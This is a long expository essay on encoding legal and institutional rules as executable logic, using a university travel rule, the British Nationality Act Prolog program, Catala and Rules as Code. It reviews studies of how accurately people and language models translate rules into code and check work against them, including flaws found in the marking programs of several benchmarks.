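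Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) built the programming language *Catala* on this logic because they found the same pattern throughout French and American statutes. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code. Paragraph (a) lets people who sell their home exclude the profit from their taxable income if they owned and lived in it for two of the previous five years. Reading only that paragraph would give the wrong answer in many cases, because paragraph (b) limits the exclusion to $250,000, raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and withdraws the exclusion from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

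### The travel rule as a formula

Let t be a trip, and let each letter stand for a statement that is either true or false of it:

- E: the traveller is an employee.
- I: the trip is international.
- B: the trip is on university business.
- S: the trip is to Canada or Mexico and lasts less than 72 hours.
- D: the dean has granted a written exception for the trip.
- G: the employee registered the trip before departure.

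With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rule becomes two lines:

Must register(t) = E ∧ I ∧ B ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬D

Breach(t) = Must register(t) ∧ ¬G

The first line determines whether the obligation exists, and the second compares that obligation with what the employee did. In each of the next three examples, an employee has finished an international trip on university business that nobody registered, so E, I and B are true and G is false.

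| Unregistered trip | S | D | Must register? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours in Toronto | True | False | No | Pass |
| Exactly 72 hours in Mexico City | False, as 72 is not less than 72 | False | Yes | Fail |
| 48 hours in Paris, with the dean's written exception | False, as Paris is not in Canada or Mexico | True | No | Pass |

Small slips would change these results. A programmer who wrote "no more than 72" instead of "less than 72" would pass the Mexico City trip. The guide also joins its two exceptions with "and", as English usually does in a list, although either is enough. Anyone who copied that "and" into a condition for exemption would require both a short trip to Canada or Mexico and a letter from the dean, so the Toronto and Paris trips would both fail.

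The two passes also rest on different facts. If the dean is later found never to have signed the letter, only the Paris verdict changes. This is one reason to record the grounds for each verdict along with it.

Writing a rule as a formula can also expose changes in meaning that look like tidying. The guide prints another travel clause, about who may grant exceptions, before and after rewriting. In the original, a dean may grant an exception for travel of less than 72 hours, and the chancellor decides other cases. The rewritten clause limits the dean's power to short trips to Canada or Mexico, so a 48-hour trip to Paris now needs the chancellor's approval. UW–Madison presents the two versions as having the same intent. The rewritten clause also conflicts with the travel rule in the table, because it requires the Toronto traveller to obtain a written exception that the travel rule gives automatically.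 Both are teaching examples, but an encoder who had to define D for each version would have noticed the difference.

### What the wording doesn't settle

The formula looks complete only because the table supplied true or false for every letter. In practice somebody has to work out those values, and the wording of the travel rule doesn't always determine them.

The 72 hours can be counted in more than one way. In January, when Madison and Mexico City keep the same time, an employee leaves home at 8 a.m. on Monday and lands in Mexico City at 3 p.m. She flies out at 10 a.m. on Thursday and gets home at 6 p.m. She spent 67 hours in Mexico but 82 hours travelling, so S is true on one count and false on the other. It is also unclear how the rule applies to someone who spends 40 hours in Toronto and then 40 in Mexico City. Section 121 has a similar problem with "2 years", which a separate tax regulation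 solves by counting every year as 365 days. Merigoux and colleagues deliberately left years out of Catala's units of duration, so that an encoder has to write 730 days and make the choice visible. The university could settle how to count the 72 hours by adding one sentence on when the count starts and stops.

The travel rule doesn't specify when the dean must sign an exception. For example, an employee returns from Paris on Friday, and the dean signs an exception on Monday. If D means that the dean signed before departure, the trip can never pass the check. If D means that a signed exception exists on the day of the check, the trip fails on Friday and passes on Monday. The rewritten clause on exceptions requires approval before departure, and adding a few words to the travel rule would impose the same requirement.

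"University business" is harder to define. Suppose an employee attends a two-day conference in Mexico City and stays for eight days' holiday. The university could call a trip business if work takes up at least half the days, and software could apply that test. But this would exempt a ten-day trip with four full days of negotiations. Counting any trip that includes university work might be better, since registering a trip unnecessarily takes only a few minutes, but then answering one work email would turn a holiday into university business. However much people improve the definition, they can still meet a trip it doesn't fit. This makes the term open-textured, unlike the hours, which were only unspecified.

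Diver, writing about legislation, treats this openness as part of how law works. Legislators know that they can't fix in advance how people will understand a provision in every situation, so its meaning has to be settled when someone applies it. He adds that any rule can be put into formal terms, and that the questions that matter are how, with what effects, and for whom. A fixed definition of university business might be acceptable for the sake of quick answers about travel registration, but a fixed definition of "good character" in a citizenship application would be much harder to defend, because a wrong answer could deprive someone of a nationality.

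### Why a check needs a third verdict

Without an undetermined verdict, software would have to guess whether B is true for the holidaymaker in Mexico City. It would record a breach against her if it guessed true, but guessing false in such cases would clear everyone whose trip is doubtful.

Three-valued logic avoids this by letting a statement be true, false or unknown. An "and" statement is false if any part is false, true if all parts are true, and otherwise unknown. The negation of an unknown statement is also unknown.

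For a finished 48-hour trip to Toronto that was half conference and half sightseeing, B is unknown, but S is true, so ¬S is false and the employee didn't have to register. The trip passes, and nobody has to decide what university business means. For the ten-day trip to Mexico City, with no registration and no letter from the dean, every other part of the first line is true, so the result depends on B alone. The verdict is undetermined, and the useful reason to attach to it is that the trip fails if it was university business. Software can therefore ask for a person's judgement only when it would change the result.

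A check can return "undetermined" for several reasons. If nobody recorded when the employee returned, someone can look it up. If the rule doesn't define how to count hours, the office that owns the rule should define it once for everybody. If the trip hasn't begun, the check can run again at departure. Only a trip that is part business and part holiday needs someone to judge the individual case. An agent that received only the word "undetermined" couldn't tell which of these to do.

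### The British Nationality Act as a program

Programs were giving this kind of qualified answer forty years ago. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into a form of logic that computers could run. For vague requirements such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", the program assumed that the person met them and stated the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

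They used Prolog, a language whose programs consist of statements of the form "A if B and C". Under section 1(1) of the Act, someone born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a citizen or was settled there. In shortened form, their rules were:

- x is a citizen if x's birthplace is the UK, x's birth date y is no earlier than commencement, and x has a qualifying parent on y.
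- x has a qualifying parent on y if some parent of x is a citizen on y.
- x has a qualifying parent on y if some parent of x is settled in the UK on y.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions and asks the user for facts it can't derive, such as where Peter was born and who his father is. The user can answer a question with "why" to see the rule that prompted it. At the end, the user can ask "how" to see the chain of rules behind the result.

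Sergot and colleagues had to keep revising parts of the program they had already written. Section 1(3) deals with people who are not citizens under the two previous subsections, so the program had to record which provision made someone a citizen, and when. They later reached section 47, which lets parents make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth. The Act counts a man as the father of only his legitimate children, so "x is a parent of y" had to become "x is a parent of y on date z", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. UW–Madison's advice to write paragraphs that make sense on their own helps a search program, but someone encoding a rule still has to read the whole document.

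The Act was a good choice because it is fairly self-contained and, when work began in the summer of 1983, no court rulings had yet complicated it. Sergot and colleagues tried the program on a limited number of real and invented people and never meant it to become a working service. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* describes the program as a proof of concept covering parts of the Act.

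They also claimed that the rules organisations use to manage themselves have exactly the same character as legislation, and suggested building payroll software directly from sick-pay law, pension schemes and holiday rules. This is convincing for holiday entitlement, which, like citizenship, is a status that follows from facts. For the travel rule, the program also needs a definition of being in breach, which the second line of the formula supplies.

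### Rules as Code

Governments took up the idea again in the late 2010s under the name Rules as Code, a term coined by a New Zealand government team called Better Rules. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), describes how this would change rulemaking. At present, drafters finish a law, and then each agency and company affected by it writes its own program from the text. Under Rules as Code, governments would replace these separate programs with one official coded version, which they would write while drafting the law.

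In 2020 this was still mostly a plan. Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that had adopted it on a large scale, and they left open what legal force the coded version would have. Some supporters want something more modest. Matthew Waddington, whom Diver quotes, would use code to show drafters and readers the logic of a statute, without automating any decisions.

The languages are used in practice, especially for taxes and benefits, where the rules are already close to arithmetic. OpenFisca, a French open-source system, calculates taxes and benefits from encoded legislation. According to Diver, the Dutch tax authority's internal systems and website both run RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule has the pattern "result if condition". Catala places each piece of code directly under the paragraph of law it translates, so that a lawyer and a programmer can write and check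 it together.

When Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the government's implementation. They also proved that the core steps in translating Catala into an ordinary program preserve its meaning. The proof doesn't cover the earlier step, in which a person reads the statute and decides how to encode it, so it doesn't rule out errors there.

### How Prolog and Catala treat exceptions

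In Sergot and colleagues' Prolog program, a general rule includes its exceptions as a negative condition. Section 11 of the Act made certain people citizens on the day it took effect, subject to a list of exclusions. The encoded rule therefore ends with "and not [x is prevented by 11.2 from acquiring British citizenship at commencement]", and separate rules define who is prevented. The travel rule would end with "and not [t is exempt]", with one rule exempting short trips to Canada or Mexico and another exempting trips with the dean's letter. A 48-hour trip to Toronto with a letter meets both exemptions, but the result is the same as meeting one.

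In Catala, the encoder writes the general case without mentioning its exceptions, then marks each later definition that overrides it with the word "exception". This suits section 121, where paragraph (a) does not mention the limits that follow. The program tests the exceptions before the general case. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its result. If none applies, the program uses the general case, as long as the condition for the general case holds. If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

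By that definition, the Toronto trip with a dean's letter would stop the program, even though both exceptions lead to the same answer. The encoder would have to combine them into one exception with an "or", or rank one above the other. This is a nuisance here, but the check is useful when exceptions disagree. Suppose the university adds that every trip to a place under a health warning must be registered, however short, and Toronto comes under a warning. If the encoder adds this to the Prolog program as another rule for when registration is required, it overrides the short-trip exemption without reporting a conflict, whether or not the university intended that. If the encoder adds it to the Catala program as an unranked exception, the first short trip to Toronto causes a conflict, and someone has to decide which provision prevails.

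Prolog treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to show Q fails, a method called negation as failure. This is safe only if the program has access to everything that could establish Q. Under the Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple encoding fails to show that either of them qualifies, concludes that neither does, and denies the child citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result. Sergot and colleagues worked around this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only once both parents had been identified.

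Under negation as failure, the program treats a dean's exception to the travel rule as nonexistent unless it can find one. This is reasonable if deans must enter every exception in a register, but unfair to the traveller if deans grant exceptions by email. Catala similarly treats yes-or-no conditions as false unless a rule makes them true. Other kinds of data have no default, and the program stops if it needs a value that nobody supplied. So neither language returns "undetermined" unless the encoder provides for it. In Catala, an encoder could declare that a dean's exception is "granted", "refused" or "not recorded", and write what follows from each.

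## How faithfully people and language models translate rules into code

An encoded rule can handle exceptions and missing facts correctly and still differ from the rule the institution adopted. A rule's meaning can easily change even when it is only rewritten in clearer English. For example, the rewritten exceptions clause in UW–Madison's guide no longer lets a dean exempt short trips outside Canada and Mexico.

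The new clause also changes what happens when an employee loses the dean's letter. The old clause allows exceptions "provided that documentation is retained", so on a strict reading the employee also loses the exception. The new clause makes keeping the letter a separate duty, so the employee would still be exempt from registering the trip but would have broken the records rule. Elsewhere in the guide, a rewrite changes "an exception" from the dean to "a written exception", so a dean's spoken permission no longer counts.

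Context that the guide leaves out might explain the change of destination. The old clause begins "As noted above", so an earlier section of the imagined policy might already have limited short-trip exceptions to Canada and Mexico. If it did, the rewriter was right to add that limit to the clause. Readers can't tell from the two clauses alone, and a programmer who received only the new one would have no reason to question the limit.

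### How far people agree

Legally trained people also produce different rules from the same text. In a late 2020 experiment by Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley, three research assistants with legal training separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi call this the only earlier experiment they know of that measured agreement between legal coders.

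The assistants used Defeasible Deontic Logic, a formal language that has symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition and lets an encoder rank conflicting rules. An encoder first defines atoms, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then combines them into if-then rules. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four "fair dealing" exceptions, which let people use protected work for purposes such as research, parody or news reporting. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms, then worked alone on three other sections, about what copyright covers and when someone infringes it.

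The researchers measured agreement between two encoders by dividing the number of atoms they had in common by the average number each had written, and did the same for rules. If one encoder wrote 40 atoms, the other wrote 60, and 10 were the same, agreement would be 10/50, or 20 percent. In the first week, agreement averaged 4 percent for atoms and zero for rules.

Many of the mismatches were trivial. The program compared the text of the atoms, so two atoms could differ only because of tense or capitalization, and an encoder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. But some mismatches changed what the encoded law requires. One section lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to when judging whether a use is fair. One of the three encoders recorded these as plain facts instead of obligations, which omits the duty to consider them.

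The table shows these results alongside those of Bhuiyan and colleagues, who used the same Act. The "after matching" columns show a second comparison, made after researchers reconciled differences in wording.

| Who encoded, and how | Atoms in common | After matching | Rules in common | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Three assistants, with an agreed list of atoms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
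| Two trained groups of students, alone | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Two trained groups of students, with researchers monitoring | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Agreeing on a list of atoms gave the assistants a common vocabulary, but most of their rules still differed. The two weeks also covered different sections, so some of the increase may be due to easier provisions.

Bhuiyan and colleagues taught a complete encoding method to eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. The students learned to build atoms from five sentence patterns, so that different encoders would turn the same phrase into the same atom. They then marked obligations, permissions and prohibitions before writing the if-then rules. The two groups produced nearly identical work while researchers monitored them. When they worked without monitoring, on the fair-dealing sections and one other, they had only 38 percent of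 their rules in common, even after matching.

The method may well have helped, since the Australian assistants had reached 17 percent on most of the same sections. But the comparison is weak because it is between groups of students working in a second language and individuals with encoding experience. The high agreement under monitoring may also partly reflect the researchers' own reading of the Act.

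Neither experiment measured whether the encodings would give the same verdicts, which is what matters to a person whose work the software checks. Two encodings can reach the same verdict in every case even if they have no written rules in common. But if one of them leaves out a single exception, it can give the opposite verdict to everyone who relies on that exception, even when all the other rules match.

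### Code that runs and code that is right

Encoding rules by hand is slow. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) cites anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages a day and risks burning out. A language model can draft code much faster, and the code often runs.

In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) used GPT-4o to translate the data breach reporting laws of 13 American states into Python. Nearly all the resulting code compiled, but that shows only that it follows Python's grammar. A program that gave a company 90 days to report a breach when the law allows 30 would also compile. They also checked how well the code captured labelled features of each provision, and it did well on most of them. This is closer to a test of meaning, but a program can contain all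 the right pieces and still combine them wrongly.

*AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from the Digital Benefits Network at Georgetown University, reports experiments on SNAP, which helps Americans buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to Americans on low incomes. The team first asked GPT-4o to find the rules in policy documents by itself, but the results changed with the wording of the request. They then gave it a template to fill in. Without the documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, which vary less between states. Adding the documents largely corrected the errors in the limits.

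The team then asked GPT-4o for a program to decide who is eligible. A simple request produced code that ran, though unstably, and gave incorrect results. Detailed instructions produced code that ran better and was partly correct. In a third design, GPT-4o summarised the policy, rewrote the summary as pseudocode (program logic in ordinary words) and turned that into code. The final program didn't run. Splitting the job into steps adds risk because each restatement can change the rule, as happened with the Wisconsin clause, and the next step has only the altered version to work from. The team finished this work in February 2025, so the scores are out of date.

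Dutch planning law provides a more direct test of meaning. The Dutch government runs a website where people can find out whether they need a permit for, say, a wind turbine. Experts wrote the decision models behind it, and the government publishes them with links to the relevant articles of law. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 write its own versions of 95 of these models. It received either the articles alone or the articles with labels marking who does what to whom, a list of the official model's inputs and outputs, or both. The list brought the layout of the generated models much closer to that of the official ones, while the labels added little.

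Graus could run the official and generated versions of 58 of the models on every possible combination of answers, 13,080 in total. On average, the two versions agreed on only 51 to 53 percent of the combinations. Of these models, 34 only report whether an application or notification meets its requirements. GPT-5.1's versions of those matched the official ones about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The other 24 sort activities into outcomes such as "permit required" or "general rules apply", and GPT-5.1's versions matched 40 to 43 percent of the time. Most of those 24 contain a placeholder input fixed at "false", and leaving them out raises the figure to 57 percent.

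This test is harsh in some ways, since it gives absurd combinations of facts as much weight as common ones and Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning. Newer models may do better. But every version in the test had the list of inputs, so experts had already decided which facts matter, which is a large part of interpreting a rule. In the better of the two conditions tested, a third of the 58 models matched the official version completely in at least one of five attempts. This is encouraging, but only someone who already has the right answers can tell which attempt to keep.

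Two examples show why reviewers shouldn't judge an encoding by how closely its diagram resembles the official one. GPT-5.1's version of a rule on wind-turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 for similarity of layout but gave the official answer only 30 percent of the time. Its version of a rule on alarm systems used two decision steps instead of nine, yet agreed with the official model on every combination of inputs.

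Graus also found that the layouts were less similar where the law used longer sentences. This fits UW–Madison's advice to write one idea per sentence. But the longer sentences may simply contain harder rules, and layout is a poor guide to whether the answers are right.

### Typical errors

The errors often resemble those in the Wisconsin clause. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) used a language model to encode Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets out when an organisation may lawfully process personal data. The model divided material inconsistently between main rules and sub-rules, and sometimes simplified or added to a condition in ways that changed what a term covered. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) describes similar work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced most failures in their GDPR encodings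 to choices about abstraction and few to faulty logic.

In a small test reported in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4, a much older model, to encode four legal statements. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those three imposed an obligation on the wrong people. In one, GPT-4 had written the correct expectation in the comments beside the faulty code.

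Results for organisations' policies look better. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that the rules models generated from AI policy documents came close to those people wrote, though it warns that models can still produce plausible rules that are wrong. Agreement with one set of human-written rules is also a fairly weak standard, because trained people differ so much when they encode the same text.

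### Test cases from the people who own the rule

An institution can look for such errors by having the office responsible for a rule write test cases before it sees the code. Each case gives facts and the verdict the office expects. One case, a 48-hour trip to France with the dean's approval, would expose the change to the exceptions clause, because the traveller is exempt under the old clause but not the new one. Writing cases can also improve the rule. If the office can't agree on a verdict, it has found a gap that a programmer would otherwise fill by guessing.

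Test cases can miss an error if nobody thinks of the situation that exposes it. An office that is used to short trips to Toronto may write all its cases about Toronto and none about France. Testing every combination of facts, as Graus did, avoids this problem for small rules, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, and 20 facts give more than a million. Graus also had the official models to supply the right answers, which an institution encoding a rule for the first time doesn't have.

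Whoever writes the tests should also work separately from whoever writes the code. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* uses one chain of instructions to produce both the code and the test cases, and experts review the result. Without that review, a model that misread an article could repeat the mistake in its tests, and the incorrect code would pass them.

### Links back to the source text

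An encoder can also link each condition in the code to the words that justify it. Waddington, whom Diver quotes, wants any encoding of legislation to be traceable to the text, without extra material based on assumptions about how officials will carry it out. Links make such additions easier to spot. For example, if someone had encoded the new Wisconsin clause, a reviewer looking in the old clause for the source of "to Canada or Mexico" would have found none.

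Omissions are harder to find when the reviewer starts from the code, because a missing condition has no line there. So the reviewer also has to go through the source text and mark each phrase as encoded or deliberately left out. Links to whole articles, like those in the Dutch models, are too coarse for this.

A correct link also doesn't show that the encoder understood the words. The assistant who turned obligations into plain facts could still have linked each one to the right line of the Copyright Act. A reviewer who compares a condition only with the sentence beside it may miss a definition elsewhere that changes what the sentence means.

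### Comparing two independent encodings

If two people or models encode a rule separately, software can search for cases on which their versions disagree. The two Wisconsin clauses show how this works. Let H mean that a trip lasts less than 72 hours, C that it is to Canada or Mexico, L that the dean has approved an exception, and K that the chancellor has. With ∨ for "or", and leaving record-keeping aside, the clauses become:

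Exempt under the old clause = (H ∧ L) ∨ (¬H ∧ K)

Exempt under the new clause = (H ∧ C ∧ L) ∨ (¬(H ∧ C) ∧ K)

A program called a solver can look for values that make one formula true and the other false. Here it would find two patterns, both involving short trips outside Canada and Mexico. If only the dean has approved the trip, the traveller is exempt under the old clause but not the new one. If only the chancellor has approved it, the traveller is exempt under the new clause but not the old one, because the old clause gives the chancellor only the "other cases". Few readers would think to test the second pattern. To resolve it, the university itself would have to say whether a chancellor may grant what a dean may grant.

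Vernie and Grabmair did this on a larger scale. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each encoded ten provisions of European Union law. Because the encodings divided the provisions differently, Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the conditions that meant the same thing. Of the 360 possible pairs, 304 had enough in common to compare, and about half of those disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their conditions were hardly more likely to agree.

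The most striking disagreement concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain systems that infer a person's race from biometric data such as facial measurements, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Vernie and Grabmair's example is a system sold to police forces that doesn't label or filter lawfully acquired data. The models produced four encodings that prohibit it and four that permit it, because they interpreted the exception differently: some limited the police part to lawfully acquired data and others didn't. Legal commentators also dispute how the exception is structured. Comparing the encodings revealed a question that a lawyer, rather than a majority vote of the models, should settle before anyone relies on the code.

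Comparing two encodings of a rule can't reveal an error they share. EU law on unfair contract terms applies to terms that the parties didn't negotiate individually. Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for a term to count as not individually negotiated when either should have been enough, and comparing its encoding with others exposed the mistake. But Kimi and GLM-5.1 both treated one example of such a term, a clause drafted in advance, as the whole definition, so comparing their encodings didn't reveal that error. Models that learned from largely the same texts may share many misreadings, and a human encoder who starts from a model's draft isn't independent of it.

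The matching step can also go wrong. Vernie and Grabmair inspected Claude's matches and found them mostly accurate, but Claude had sometimes failed to pair conditions that they thought belonged together. They had no agreed answers to measure its accuracy against, and producing some would have required experts to resolve the ambiguities under study.

### Translating the code back into prose

The people who know what a rule should mean often can't read the code. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos describe this problem for logical versions of the GDPR, which legal experts have to validate but whose notation they are unlikely to know. Translating the code back into prose lets them review it, if the prose accurately describes what the code does.

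Vernie and Grabmair had Claude Opus 4.6 turn selected disagreements into short stories, such as one about a gym member whose contract limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. A lawyer can judge a story like this much more easily than a list of true and false conditions. But the researchers didn't measure how accurately the stories represented the original cases, and a lawyer who reads an inaccurate story will give an opinion on a different case.

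An explanation can also state a rule correctly when the code it describes gets the rule wrong. Anyone who read only the comments in Wiles's example would have approved a program that put the obligation on the wrong people. The risk is probably greater when the model writing the explanation can see the source text, because it can take the correct rule from there and miss the error in the code.

It would be safer to give the translator only the code, or to use a fixed template that prints every condition in turn. The prose would be clumsy. For the new Wisconsin clause, it might read: "The dean's approval counts only if the trip lasts less than 72 hours and the trip is to Canada or Mexico." Showing the dean that sentence would give her a chance to object, as she probably would if she had been approving short trips to France.

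## Checking a piece of work against the rules

Once an encoded rule matches what the institution meant, software can check work against it. A full check involves selecting the rules that apply, establishing the facts about the work, evaluating each rule on those facts, and returning a verdict with the provision it is based on. Choosing the wrong rules or recording the facts incorrectly can make the verdict wrong even if each rule is evaluated correctly.

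### One check from start to finish

Suppose an agent has drafted a nursing module on medicines that will run from September 2027. The lecturer in charge wants to know whether it meets the assessment rule from the first section, which requires a module to assess each learning outcome at least once unless an outside body examines it.

The software begins with the rule's record. ASSESS-017 is in force from September 2026 and applies to every module in a degree programme, so selecting it depends on whether this module belongs to one. Several rules can also apply at once. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about policies, includes a traveller whose contract allows first-class tickets although the standard policy restricts them, and the contract has priority. In another example, a claim paid from a grant must satisfy both the university's policy and the sponsor's.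 If the software overlooks a rule, it returns no verdict on it, and few readers notice the omission. It should therefore also list the rules it excluded and why.

The module has four learning outcomes. Its specification lists an essay for outcomes 1 and 2, and a practical exam for outcome 3. No assessment lists outcome 4, which is about calculating doses, and outcome 4 is not in the register of externally examined outcomes.

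The software can then evaluate the rule for each outcome o of the module m:

Breach(m, o) = ¬Assessed(m, o) ∧ ¬External(m, o)

Outcomes 1 to 3 pass because an assessment covers each of them. For outcome 4, the module fails if the office that keeps the register has confirmed that it is complete. Otherwise the verdict is undetermined. Supposing the register is complete, the software might return this:

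| Part of the verdict | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Fail, for outcome 4 |
| Provision relied on | ASSESS-017, in the version in force from 1 September 2026 |
| Facts used | No assessment lists outcome 4 (module specification, third draft); no outside body examines it (register, confirmed complete) |
| What would change the result | An assessment that covers outcome 4, or a new entry in the register |

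With this record the lecturer can repair the draft, or object that one of the facts is wrong.

### Three kinds of checker

A rule engine can evaluate facts from a database or a form. Alternatively, a language model can read the source text and the module specification and give its own verdict. In a third design, a language model reads the specification and extracts the facts, and a rule engine evaluates them.

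| Checker | Where it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine using structured records | Dates, sums and nested exceptions, with the same verdict every time | The encoding is wrong, or a record is missing or false |
| Language model reading the source text | Prose, open-textured terms and cases nobody foresaw | It skips a condition or miscalculates, and its verdict may change when someone rewords the case |
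| Language model extracting facts for a rule engine | Prose descriptions of work, with repeatable evaluation | The model extracts a wrong fact, or the list of facts has no place for one that matters |

The last failure is easy to overlook. Suppose one question on the list is whether any assessment names outcome 4. None does, but the specification describes a dose calculation as part of the practical exam. A model filling in the list would correctly answer "no", and the engine would fail the module. A model that read everything might detect that the exam does test the outcome and that somebody forgot to record this.

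### What happens when all three get the same rules

*RuleArena* (2024) tests rule application on airline baggage fees, income tax, and National Basketball Association (NBA) rules on player transactions. When it appeared, even the strongest models, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, solved almost none of its hardest problems. They had trouble combining several rules and ignoring irrelevant information.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) compared direct reading with the divided design on RuleArena, to which they added a fourth set of cases about workplace conduct. In the divided design, Claude Opus 4.7 turned each policy into a logic program once. For every case, a smaller model then filled in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a solver worked out the result. In direct reading, the same smaller model read the whole policy and answered. They counted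 an answer as right only if it matched exactly. The table shows results for the largest and smallest of their four models. Where they tried two prompts for direct reading, it shows the better result.

| Cases | GPT-OSS-120B, reading | GPT-OSS-120B, extracting | Granite 8B, reading | Granite 8B, extracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 10% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
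| NBA transactions | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

Nair and colleagues also reworded every case in six ways, for example by adding misleading context or a frustrated tone. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on baggage fees fell from 38 to 27 percent when it read the policy, but only from 100 to 98 percent when it extracted facts for a solver. Rewording can lower the solver's accuracy only by changing what the model extracts. Using a solver also took about a tenth as much text per baggage case, because the model didn't have to read the policy each time.

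The solver made no real difference in checking workplace conduct because those rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs. Once the model has decided whether the description fits the rule, the solver has little left to compute. An institution would likewise gain little by encoding a requirement for "appropriate" supervision if a model still had to decide what was appropriate.

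On income tax, all four models scored 31 percent with the solver. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to fail equally often by misreading the cases, so the cause is probably something they shared, such as the encoded tax rules or the list of facts. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their encodings have gaps. A rule engine with a faulty encoding repeats the error in every case, but correcting the encoding once fixes them all.

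In 94 of the 300 baggage cases, the encoded policy allowed two or three answers because the rules didn't specify which of several bags travelled free. The researchers set the solver to choose the cheapest answer. That seems fair to passengers, but it is a decision about what the policy means, which a real airline would have to make.

The low scores for direct reading exaggerate the solver's advantage. The models' direct answers on tax averaged only about 28 tokens, too few to write out a tax calculation. The four models were also far from the strongest available. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) had three newer models read the forms and answer the same 300 tax cases directly. Haiku 5.5 got 209 right, GPT-6 Luna 241 and Gemma 4 31B 195, or between 65 and 80 percent. Xiao and Cai accepted answers that were close enough, while Nair and colleagues required an exact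 match, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, looser marking alone probably doesn't account for a rise from 10 percent or less.

A model can also write a new program for each case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared this with direct answers on 6,232 tasks about tax, baggage, immigration and housing, and looked closely at a hard subset of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 6 percent of the hard baggage cases right by answering directly, and 86 percent by writing programs after seeing worked examples. On hard tax calculations, direct answers did better, at 41 percent compared with 22 percent for programs. The models date from 2025 and the hard subsets are small, some with as few as 28 cases, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that neither method was consistently better.

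The two methods also failed differently. Programs more often didn't run and gave no answer, while direct answers were more often wrong. Dou and colleagues count both as errors, but an institution should prefer a check that visibly fails, because someone can then do it by hand. This is only a partial safeguard, since many of the programs ran and gave wrong answers.

### Faulty checks inside the tests

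The programs that mark these tests check work against written requirements, as rule engines do. Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks and found mistakes in many of these programs, so their audit is also evidence about how rule engines go wrong.

On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract line 21 from line 18 and enter zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the subtraction was 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. The reference program used the negative number instead of zero and calculated a refund of $387, but following the instruction gives $703 owed. The marking program therefore rejected answers from models that had followed the form. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 241 to 261.

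Two mistakes can cancel out. In a DeonticBench case, Alice supports her father Bob and is entitled to a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for him. The reference program counted Bob twice and Alice not at all, so it reached the correct total of $4,000. A test that compares only final amounts would pass that program, even though the same logic would give no exemption to a taxpayer without dependants. This is a reason to check the steps recorded in a verdict as well as the result.

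Other marking programs were less strict than the written requirement. In a simulated office, an agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget would cover it. The program checked only for the totals, so it gave full marks to replies that reversed the conclusion about the budget. Another program allowed up to 24 hours between scheduled requests, although the requirement was at most one hour. An institution's checks could have the same faults for years if nobody compared them with the source text, because people whose work passed would have no reason to complain.

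In one test of whether an agent's recorded actions broke a policy, Xiao and Cai also found 60 groups of identical cases whose official answers included both "violation" and "no violation". A checker that gives identical cases the same verdict must therefore disagree with the official answers at least 61 times. The summaries of the agents' actions may have omitted whatever distinguished the cases, or some of the answers may be wrong. If the summaries omitted that information, the correct verdict on such a case is "undetermined", which the test didn't allow.

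A smaller problem is that scores can leave out checks that return nothing. On a test about government policy documents, the marking program excluded every question for which it had no usable answer. Counting those questions as failures lowered Gemma 4 31B's score from 58 to 47 percent. A university that reported 98 percent compliance among completed checks would similarly overstate its compliance if many checks had never finished.

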